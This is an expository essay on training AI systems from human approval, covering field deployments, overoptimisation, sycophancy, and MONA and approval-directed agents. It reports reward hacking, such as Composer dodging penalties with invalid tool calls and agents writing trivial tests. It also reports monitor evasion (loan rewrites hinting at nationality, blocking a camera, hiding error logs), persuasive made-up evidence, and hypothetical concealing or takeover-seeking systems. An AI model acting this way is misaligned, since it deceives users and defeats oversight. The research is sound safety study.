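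Han and colleagues had good evidence that the reward model predicted users' behaviour. They gave the same 10,000 prompts to ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which they had trained directly on hearts. The average predicted score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested it on users. The model had learned what people would press the heart for, and much of the trouble arose because a heart is weak evidence of accuracy.

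Each heart applied to a single answer, with no alternative for comparison, which also mattered less than one might expect. In a separate test, the researchers kept only one answer from each pair in an existing set of comparisons and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full comparisons. However, that data came from annotators, who judged far more consistently than users who leave a heart on one answer in a thousand.

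### Code that programmers keep or reject

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the code editor Cursor trains Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit, on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Every suggestion a programmer sees provides this feedback, whereas chat users can ignore feedback buttons. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its training method needs reactions to the current version's own suggestions, so Cursor releases each new version to users and collects their reactions within two hours.

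Jain gives a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept a suggestion, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is therefore worth 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance is worth −0.15. Tab does best by suggesting only when the chance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

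The newly trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 25. For the same requests, the new one would make 79, and programmers would still accept about 25. Having about 21 fewer bad suggestions to dismiss is a real benefit, but most of the gain seems to come from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. Jain mentions no side effects and doesn't explain how Cursor compared the two models.

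In March 2026 Cursor reported using similar training for Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which they turn users' responses into rewards, update the model, run automatic tests and release the new version. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Composer also became 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give the size of the test, so it's hard to judge how reliable such small improvements are.

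The developers are more open about two side effects. Composer uses commands called tool calls to read files or run programs, and the developers originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward.

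Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done object to behavior that would pass a benchmark. This is plausible for a coding agent that stops editing code, but less so for flattery, which users may enjoy. For example, the GPT-4o update passed a trial with real users before it failed after its public release.

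### Learning from the finished code

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how CodeBuddy, a coding tool from the Chinese company Tencent, learns from the code programmers eventually write, which is a different signal from their approval. In the example of the blunt letter, this would be like the woman rewriting the letter herself and the developer training the assistant on her version.

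1. When CodeBuddy makes a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor.
2. It watches what appears between those two pieces of code, whether the programmer accepts the suggestion, changes it or types something else.
3. Once the programmer moves to another file or edits the surrounding code, the system takes what is in the gap as the finished answer.
4. A language model cuts this answer down to the part that would have been useful at the time. A further check removes faulty code, passwords and other unsuitable examples.
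5. The developers train CodeBuddy to produce the shortened answer from the original surroundings.

CodeBuddy had more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each made an average of 273 requests a day, but its main training set contained only 50,000 examples. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the share of their code that came from the model rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. For users outside the company, the acceptance rate rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had learned more than the habits of Tencent's own programmers.

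The five-month figures compare one month with another while the developers kept improving how they selected and cleaned the data, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any single change. A model could raise its acceptance rate by suggesting only short, easy completions, so Dong and colleagues go too far in describing acceptance and the share of generated code as measures that nobody can game. But this would tend to lower the model's share of the code, and that share rose too, so the improvement is more convincing than a higher acceptance rate alone would be.

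The main side effect was that the model began to make too few suggestions. Some training examples teach it to suggest nothing, for instance while the programmer is deleting code. Too many of these made it overly cautious, so the developers settled on one for every ten examples with code. A programmer's finished code may also be a quick fix rather than a good solution, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, and CodeBuddy would then learn the quick fix.

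### Who reacts, and to what

Cobot's 15 most active teachers gave at least 1,313 pieces of feedback in total, counting only the minimum of 50 for everyone except M and S. Hearts on Meta AI are much rarer than feedback was for Cobot, and people leave them mainly in emotional or personal conversations. When a developer pools such reactions into one reward model, people who react help set the assistant's tone for people who never do. Feedback on code suggestions largely avoids this problem because every user either accepts a suggestion or doesn't, but it still comes only from programmers who chose the tool.

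Companies have often run randomised tests, as Meta and Cursor did, so some field evidence includes a control group. These tests compare users' reactions to different versions, but none checked whether a person who received encouraging advice made a better decision, or whether accepted code had fewer bugs a month later. Meta did find that when the share of hearts among a user's first-day reactions to answers was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. That is only a correlation, and people can also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

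Long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to weight heavily, is harder to train on. Han and colleagues warn that signals such as whether a user returns weeks later are hard to predict because they depend only loosely on any one answer. Cobot's developers had a related problem with evidence, since nobody could repeat its five months under the same conditions when the community's members and moods kept changing.

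Most public knowledge of these systems comes from the companies that built them. Meta withheld the actual rates of hearts from its chart of past tests. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o update "relatively thin", though he praised the second as much more detailed. Companies have reasons to publicise their gains, so their reports of side effects are more credible than the percentage gains they report. The goodbyes and the broken tool calls show that such failures happen in real products, but not how common they are, because a company can keep quiet about a failure that outsiders haven't noticed.

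A system may also affect someone else more than the person using it. The woman can leave a heart on the letter as soon as she has read it, but her neighbour, who has to live with a wrong deadline or a cruel sentence, can't give the system any feedback.

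## Experiments in which a learner wins approval it has not earned

The woman can judge the letter's tone by reading it, but she would have to look up the deadlines to know whether they are right. If she doesn't, she will approve of a wrong deadline as readily as a correct one. Training on her approval then reinforces whatever the learner did to produce the deadline, including making it up.

Suppose a learner knows the right deadline for 80% of the letters it writes. An honest version admits when it doesn't know, and the teacher approves of 30% of those letters. A bluffing version invents a date instead, and the date is always wrong. The teacher approves of every letter that gives a date unless she catches that the date is wrong.

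| Share of deadlines the teacher checks | Approval of the honest version | Approval of the bluffing version |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 86% | 95% |
| 70% | 86% | 86% |
| 100% | 86% | 80% |

Both versions have learned the same deadlines, but the bluffing version gets more approval unless the teacher checks at least 70% of the deadlines. Bluffing also weakens the incentive to learn. If the teacher checks a quarter of the deadlines and the bluffing version learns the right date for another 4% of letters, its approval rises by only one percentage point, because she would have caught only a quarter of those errors.

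The learner doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. Training makes approved answers more likely, and teachers approve many of the bluffs. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it.

### Overoptimisation

Measuring how far approval diverges from quality requires judging the true quality of many answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this work by using a large reward model in place of the human teacher and defining its scores as the true quality.

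1. The large model, which had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numerical settings), chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those choices.
3. They optimised a language model's answers for a small model's score and tracked what the large model thought of them.

They optimised the answers either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. With both methods, the true score rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's score went on rising. For best-of-n sampling, the true score followed the formula

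R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised answers have moved from what the original model would write. α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast further optimisation erodes the gain. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | Distance, d | True score, R |
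|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing the best of ten. Gao and colleagues developed the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is similar, with log d in place of the second d.

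Random error in the small model can't easily explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true score plus noise, and the noise varies as much as the true scores do. Answers that score 4 points above average are then truly 2 points better on average, and answers that score 6 points above average are truly 3 points better, so true quality still rises with the score. If true quality falls instead, either the noise is less simple than this or optimisation is finding answers that the small model systematically overrates.

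More comparisons and larger reward models both raised the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The penalty that developers use in RLHF to keep a model close to its starting point had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from that starting point, the true score was no higher with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

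In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. They used GPT-4 to judge quality. Developers therefore can't avoid overoptimisation just by leaving out the separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much extra data helps. They treated the scores of a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true scores, and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best true score a learner could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%, from 2.5 to 3.6. The same trend held when about a third of the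 comparisons had the wrong label. A formula using log M fitted almost as well, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

Their theory also suggests that the KL divergence a developer allows during optimisation should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies an increase of only about 2.3.

In all of these experiments, a model supplied the true scores. The experiments show that a learner can exploit errors in a model of the teacher, which is easier than fooling the teacher. They also relied on comparisons collected in advance, whereas Christiano and colleagues kept collecting new ones during training, so people could mark down any new tricks the learner found.

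### A preference for agreement

Flattery works on human raters. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined the comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train assistants to be helpful. They fitted a statistical model to predict which of two answers a rater chose from 23 features, including whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

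When two answers were alike on the other 22 features, raters were more likely to choose the one that matched the user's beliefs. This is direct evidence that human approval can reward sycophancy, but some agreement is deserved, since users are often right.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also graded whether the user's claim was valid. In three collections of human comparisons, preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, the size of the difference varied between collections, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. The study concludes that preference data favors agreement in some cases, depending on the topic, the user and the instructions to raters. This is a considerably weaker claim than that human raters generally teach flattery.

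*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared preference data with the example exchanges that developers train a model on before RLHF. The researchers identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy in each model and measured how strongly both kinds of data matched it. Preference data scored as more sycophantic than the example exchanges for only one model, OLMo 3. Some of an assistant's flattery may therefore come from the answers it learned to imitate before RLHF.

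A slight preference for agreement can have a large effect once a developer optimises for it. Suppose flattering answers win 52% of comparisons against honest ones of the same quality. The Bradley–Terry model scores them 0.08 higher. In the idealised form of RLHF that Aouad and colleagues use, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score / penalty weight), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A model that originally flattered half the time will now do so 54% of the time if the penalty weight is 0.5, and 83% of the time if it is 0.05.

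These numbers are invented, but they show why an assistant can have a large bias even when the bias in its data is small. They may also help explain why GPT-4o became so noticeably sycophantic after an update that OpenAI later withdrew. A developer can't assume that mild sycophancy in the ratings will lead to only mild sycophancy in the trained model.

### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes people worse at spotting a language model's errors. People evaluated the same model before and after RLHF, without being told which version they were judging.

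In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers paid more for correct judgements.

The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments and once with a general reward model built from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest available tests, because the students in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests. The table shows the results before and after RLHF.

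| Task and reward | Change in people's approval | People's error rate | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the models' answers were hardly more accurate. In one condition, the readers' judgments were less accurate than chance. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so neither group had become lazy.

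The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence, such as plausible statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests people tended to try. One of its programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program was clearer and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

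When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the persuasive errors.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the results. After reviewing the code, they argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. But they don't question the general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

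This criticism greatly limits what the experiment can show about ordinary RLHF. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, so such models can exist, and a careful person with ten minutes may not catch their errors. It is much less certain that a developer following normal practice would produce one, so the percentages in the table are a poor guide to how often that happens.

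### Users who can be manipulated

A learner could also gain approval by manipulating the teacher. In *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs for user feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users who could be manipulated. Farquhar and colleagues cite it as one of the papers that have demonstrated this kind of behaviour in language models. Since Carroll co-wrote this paper, his criticism of the study by Wen and colleagues doesn't come from general scepticism about the danger.

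A learner might single out certain users because doing so wins it more approval. Suppose one user in 50 gives a thumbs-up when an assistant encourages a reckless plan, and the other 49 give a thumbs-down. An assistant that encouraged everyone would lose far more approval than it gained. But if it can recognise the one who approves from the conversation, it gets the most approval by encouraging that person and advising the rest sensibly. A tester who sampled its conversations at random would find nothing wrong in 98% of them.

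Cobot adapted to individual users from their rewards and punishments alone, so the ability to treat people differently is not new, and it is usually welcome. When users are simulated, their designers decide how gullible they are. An experiment with such users can therefore show how a learner treats people like them, but not how many real people would respond as they do.

### What the teacher doesn't see

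The readers and students could see the whole answer, but when an agent works on a computer, the teacher may see only a summary of what happened. Lang and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a case in which an agent installs software and the person sees only a log. The agent can run a command that discards error messages, so the log doesn't show that an installation failed.

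Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failed one −5, and not trying 0. The agent has an even chance of success. If it leaves error messages on, the person sees what happened and rates attempts 2.5 on average, which is their true average value.

If the agent discards error messages, a success still shows up in the log, but a failure leaves it empty, as if the agent hadn't tried. A person who thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of hiding an error will rate that log −0.5. The average rating is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 4.75. The agent does the same thing but gets almost twice as much approval because it hides the failures.

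Hiding errors stops being an advantage only if the person assumes that every empty log hides a failure. But this person also gives −5 to an agent that sensibly decides not to try. The agent would then do better to attempt an installation with a 10% chance of success, which scores −3.5 on average, even though doing nothing is really worth 0.

The person in this model needs to see more of what the agent did. Their beliefs are always consistent with the log, so careless reasoning isn't the problem. More ratings from the same person wouldn't help, because the log would show just as little each time.

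### Whether richer feedback helps

Wen and colleagues asked evaluators only whether each answer was correct, and they suggest studying whether more detailed feedback would be harder to exploit. Their own experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would. The evaluators judged only accuracy and had a financial incentive to get it right, yet they still made many mistakes, so collecting a separate score for accuracy may not stop tone from hiding errors. If the woman still doesn't look up the deadlines, scoring them separately won't make her judgment of them any better informed.

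Asking people to mark individual faulty sentences may work better, because it makes them consider each claim. Combining several scores can also help if they have different weaknesses, because one can penalize behavior that exploits another. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the relevance score kept the learner from copying long stretches of the source passages to look complete. But each additional reward model has its own errors, which a learner can also exploit.

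Rubrics that change during training can penalise a trick once the rubric-writing model detects it. Farquhar and colleagues call this "patching" and point out that it works only for behaviour an overseer can detect. A learner trained against a weak check may learn to get past it. In the deadlines example, penalising errors that are easy to look up could leave the learner still making the ones that are hard to check.

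In a comment, unlike a score, a teacher can say what the approval covers. A teacher who writes "The tone is lovely, but I haven't checked the dates" is telling the learner not to treat the dates as approved. But a teacher who believes a false claim will praise it sincerely in a comment, just as they would give it a high score.

Waiting longer before asking for feedback would help the teacher catch some mistakes, such as a wrong deadline. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce sycophancy by showing raters a simulation of what happens after they take the advice. But feedback on eventual outcomes gives the learner a reason to influence everything that happens before the teacher responds, including what the teacher sees.

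### Agents that don't plan for approval

Another approach is to change how the learner uses approval. Paul Christiano, who later led the experiment that taught a simulated robot to do backflips, proposed such a change in 2014. His *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, and his overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Arthur doesn't choose actions to get better ratings later.

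Suppose Arthur can spend today checking deadlines, which Hugh would rate 6, or persuading Hugh that deadlines don't matter, which Hugh would rate 1. If Arthur checks the deadlines, he will earn a 6 on each of the next two days as well. If he persuades Hugh, he will earn a 10 on each.

| Action today | Rating today | Total over three days |
|---|---|---|
| Check the deadlines | 6 | 18 |
| Persuade Hugh that they don't matter | 1 | 21 |

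A learner that maximises total approval will manipulate Hugh, whereas an approval-directed agent will check the deadlines. This protection depends on Hugh recognising the manipulation. If the persuasion sounds like helpful advice and Hugh would rate it 7, the approval-directed agent will choose it too.

TAMER, the algorithm for training agents live, also picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. Christiano adds a much better-informed overseer, Hugh. Hugh's rating is hypothetical, so the agent, Arthur, can estimate what Hugh would say if he had powerful computers, many assistants, hindsight and a very long time to think. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second and each one reflects Hugh's careful thought, the system could be much smarter than Hugh. An earlier agent could also help Hugh oversee a more capable successor.

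In *Act based agents*, Christiano argues that act-based agents can tolerate some errors in their model of people. An agent needs only a vague idea of human beings to guess that its user wouldn't approve of being killed. This is less reassuring about flattery or a wrong date stated confidently than about gross harms, because an agent would have to know its overseer well to predict that he would object to those subtler faults on reflection.

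### Testing short-sighted learners

Farquhar and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, turned a similar idea into a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, it ignores the rewards the agent expects later. The agent maximises only

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where r is the reward for this step and the approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in future. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see at each step why the step is a good idea.

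The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, had two steps each, and gave both methods the same rewards. The third was a simple grid in which the agent could take many steps.

| Environment | The task | How an agent can cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write test cases for a problem, then write code that passes them | Write correct but trivial tests |
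| Loans | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on it from the rewritten text | Hint at the nationality in the rewritten text |
| Camera | Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera with one box, then push both into the hole for double the reward |

Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in all three environments. In programming, the model earned a high reward from its own easy tests, but its code did badly on thorough tests the researchers had withheld. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training but wrote better code.

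In the loan experiment, the researchers created data in which the applicant's nationality always gave the right answer and cash flow gave it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent almost never triggered the monitor, but its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without the nationality, because it had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an otherwise identical English applicant, it described the same figures as leaving "very little disposable income". MONA's decisions were about as good as they could be without the nationality, and they didn't change when the researchers altered the nationality.

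The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training, so the monitor may not have taught the ordinary agent to hide what it was doing. In one run they accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and it hinted anyway.

In the camera environment, the agent was more likely to block the camera if it planned further ahead. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to complete the task. Even with large errors, some planning horizons let it complete the task without cheating.

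The result depended on where the approval came from. In one version of the loan test, the researchers calculated approval by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and checking the result. The agent then learned to influence the frozen copy by putting hints in the text, and nationality affected the decisions again. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, not how the task turns out.

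### What short-sightedness costs

This restriction is also MONA's main drawback, because it keeps an agent from learning excellent strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, as well as harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a blunder until the game was over. An overseer who shared their view would have disapproved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it.

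MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. The researchers say it can't solve sycophancy, because a flattering answer earns approval at once. It can't stop an agent from inventing a deadline either, for the same reason. In the programming environment, the agent could still write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Developers can make steps short enough for people to judge properly, but they may not know how short that is for a very capable agent.

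Removing the incentive to plan for future reward also doesn't guarantee that the agent won't do so. It may have picked up long-term aims from other training, or learned to plan inside a single step. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect most reward hacking by monitoring. Their results on multi-step cheating are encouraging, but they come from small environments built to make such cheating possible, with automatic checks in place of human overseers.

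### Byrnes's assessment

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align brain-like AI, is sceptical of the training methods Christiano proposed for building approval-directed agents, but in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) he says the underlying idea may be worth saving. He credits Abram Demski with a clear explanation of it. An agent that wants to maximise a person's future evaluation will manipulate that person, but an agent that judges its plans by what the person would think of them now will give a plan to manipulate them a bad score.

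Byrnes describes two unsolved problems. The first is that a capable agent would consider billions or trillions of plans, too many for any person to inspect, so it needs a learned substitute for its overseer, and the substitute may depart from what the overseer really thinks. Gao and colleagues measured this kind of failure when their learners exploited small reward models. The second is that the substitute is limited to the overseer's knowledge. If the agent is inventing new technology and considers an idea the overseer has never heard of, the substitute can't evaluate it.

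Byrnes argues that human pride shows the idea can work in a capable mind. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and Alex has come to take pride in being honest. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but he wouldn't want to get it by tricking Hugh, because he can imagine what Hugh would think of that plan. Byrnes attributes such pride to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. He admits that other motives could still lead Alex to deceive Hugh, and that he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to a safe design.

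In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes explains why he wants more than an agent that seeks approval for its answers. If people ask such an agent for a plan to make AI safe and it wants them to be pleased in the short term, it will try to convince them that its plan is correct, whether or not it is. If it wants them to be pleased in the long term, he expects it to do something worse, such as try to take over and brainwash them.

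A reader of Byrnes's post on approval-directed agents asked what would correct an imagined overseer whose approval had drifted from what is good. Byrnes replied that he was offering an insight into motivation and had no plan for building a safe system. A designer could keep correcting the imagined Hugh with the real Hugh's reactions, but the real Hugh makes mistakes too. Each time he approved a wrong deadline he hadn't checked, the imagined Hugh would become a little more likely to approve the next wrong one.

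## The comparison with raising a child

Parents also approve of things they haven't checked, yet many of their children grow up to be honest even when nobody checks on them. Children work out what honesty and kindness require from smiles, scoldings, explanations and examples in thousands of situations, without a full list from their parents. Since Turing proposed his "child machine", some researchers have argued that a machine could learn values in the same way.

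### The case for an upbringing

In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, Bugaj and Goertzel (2007) argue that AGI needs an upbringing because simple rules fail. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. They start with the rule "I will not harm humans" and try to repair it. If the machine must also prevent harm, it has to decide whom to defend when people attack each other. Telling it to protect humanity as a whole isn't safe either, because people have used that aim to justify genocide. They conclude that ethical judgement can't be separated from the rest of intelligence, and that a machine has to learn it from experiences it shares with people.

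They set three conditions for the teaching. The machine must see its teachers follow their own principles, the principles must matter in situations the machine meets, and its teachers must reward or reproach it for the real moral choices it makes. They expect early AGI to learn largely by imitation, so a teacher who praises honesty and then lies to a colleague could teach it hypocrisy.

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) describes how Goertzel and Pitt planned to do this with OpenCog, an open-source AGI project.

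1. The developers give OpenCog an initial tendency to seek its teacher's approval.
2. OpenCog controls a character in a game world, where human players act as its teachers. It talks and plays with them, and also watches how they treat each other.
3. The teachers start with everyday matters such as sharing. They leave abstract ideas about justice until OpenCog has enough experience to connect them to something.
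4. When OpenCog makes a moral choice, the teachers reward or reproach it and explain why.
5. The developers repeat the teaching in other game worlds and in robot bodies, so that OpenCog can find what the situations have in common.

This plan uses explanation and example as well as approval. If it worked, it would support teaching with sentences at least as much as teaching with scores.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, argues from statistics instead, comparing values to language in Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*. Linguists spent generations writing down the rules of language, but programs based on those rules worked poorly, and programs that learned from large samples of real use did better. He thinks people are no better at writing down the rules behind their values. But people learn what others value by spending a long time close to them, so he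 expects a very intelligent machine to learn this too.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard describes a chicken-and-egg problem with this approach. Learning human values takes powerful AI, but powerful AI must already know human values to be ethical. Raising the machine like a child might avoid this problem, because it would start out weak and its values could develop along with its abilities.

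Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AGI safety research organisation, agreed that a superintelligent machine could learn human values, but objected that "capability does not imply motivation". For example, a con artist may understand what an elderly victim cares about better than her family does, without wanting to help her.

### What tutoring can speed up

*Raising AI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett, 2014) lists nine ways to tutor a learner. A tutor can give extra rewards for good moves, split a task into parts, simplify it, choose which situations the learner practises, or take over its movements. A tutor can also demonstrate the task, tell the learner what to do at each moment, explain the task beforehand, or do it together with the learner.

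They tried seven of these methods on a simple reinforcement learner, which had to cross a 15-by-15 grid, solve a small sliding puzzle, or do both. With each method, the learner reached perfect behaviour in fewer steps on at least one task. The extra rewards, for example, helped by making good and bad moves easier to tell apart. The learner got 100 for reaching the goal, with a discount factor of 0.75. If the goal is 28 moves away, the first move along the shortest path is worth 100 × 0.75²⁷, or 0.04, and a wasted move is worth 0.03, so the learner can hardly distinguish them. When the tutor subtracts 1 for each bad move, the difference becomes about a hundred times larger.

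Bieger and colleagues chose these examples to show that tutoring can help, not that it always does. They warn that a chess player who gets points for capturing pieces may put off a certain win to capture more. Every task also had a known right answer, so the experiments show that a tutor can speed up learning, but not whether a learner would adopt its tutor's values.

### Four systems that behave alike in training

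At a 2012 conference on AGI, the AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong heard several designers recommend raising an AI like a child. In *The challenges of bringing up AIs* (2012), he objected that they were projecting a theory of children's minds onto a machine whose mind might be quite alien. A machine that behaved like a good child during training could turn out in four ways, and he asked how a teacher would tell them apart. The examples in the table apply his question to an assistant that writes letters.

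| What the training produced | With the teacher watching | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly system | Looks up every deadline | Still looks up every deadline |
| A system that has learned to lie and conceal | Looks up the deadlines the teacher is likely to check | Makes up the rest |
| A system that changes outside training | Looks up every deadline | Stops doing so when it handles real cases |
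| A system with the wrong categories | Writes gently to widows | Writes bluntly to a man whose unmarried partner has died, because it doesn't count him as bereaved |

Testing more cases can reveal that a system has learned the wrong categories, but it may not reveal the other failures. Suppose a teacher thinks all four outcomes are equally likely and tries the system on 60 unfamiliar cases. If a system with the wrong categories fails 5% of such cases, its chance of passing all 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. A perfect result would therefore cut the probability of wrong categories from 25% to 1.5%. But a concealing system would also pass if it recognised the test, and so would a system that changes only outside training. The teacher would then consider each of these two outcomes, and a friendly system, about one-third likely.

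Goertzel replied that most people who favoured giving AI an upbringing weren't naively treating machines as children. He said their confidence came from understanding the particular designs, partly through rigorous reasoning and partly through intuition. He didn't claim to have a proof, but he thought OpenCog would very likely become loving and ethical if people taught it to be, even though its design differs from the human mind in many ways.

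Armstrong answered that people talking to the machine would still rely on their own picture of its mind when deciding how to respond. He asked Goertzel to describe, without using the word "love" or a synonym, what it would mean for the machine to love people, and to say which parts of OpenCog would select friendly behaviour over the other three outcomes.

Goertzel pointed out that OpenCog explicitly stores its goals and the estimated probability that an action in a given context will achieve each one. Developers could read these while the system was young and doing simple things, check that it was friendly, and then watch for a drift towards the other outcomes as it matured. He admitted that the stored probabilities might be hard to interpret in a complex system, and that his team was too busy building OpenCog to work out the argument formally. The plan was reasonable for a young OpenCog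 but weakest for the mature system that worried Armstrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had introduced the term "Friendly AI", considered concealment the easier problem in a young system with readable code. A careful developer should notice if the system's goals don't include kindness and it is nice only to get more reward. He thought changes outside training and wrong categories were much harder problems, because reading the code wouldn't reveal either.

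He illustrated the change outside training with a well-known story about a program that learned to spot tanks in photographs. All the tanks in its training pictures were photographed on cloudy days, so it failed on other pictures. The problem of wrong categories arises because people can't inspect their own categories and have to rely on examples. Someone checking whether a machine knows what a sentient being is might never think to ask about a patient in a vegetative state. Muehlhauser raised similar cases in his dialogue with Hibbard, asking whether "human" includes infants born without most of their brain, or minds copied onto a computer.

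Yudkowsky still thought a serious project would more likely than not include a stage resembling infancy, in which people slowly taught a running system. But he didn't think this stage would lead to significant progress on the two hard problems.

Another reader pointed out that people have no particularly reliable way of raising friendly children either. Society can survive some failures because one badly raised person usually has limited power. That protection disappears if a developer makes millions of copies of one badly raised AI system.

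### The four outcomes in current models

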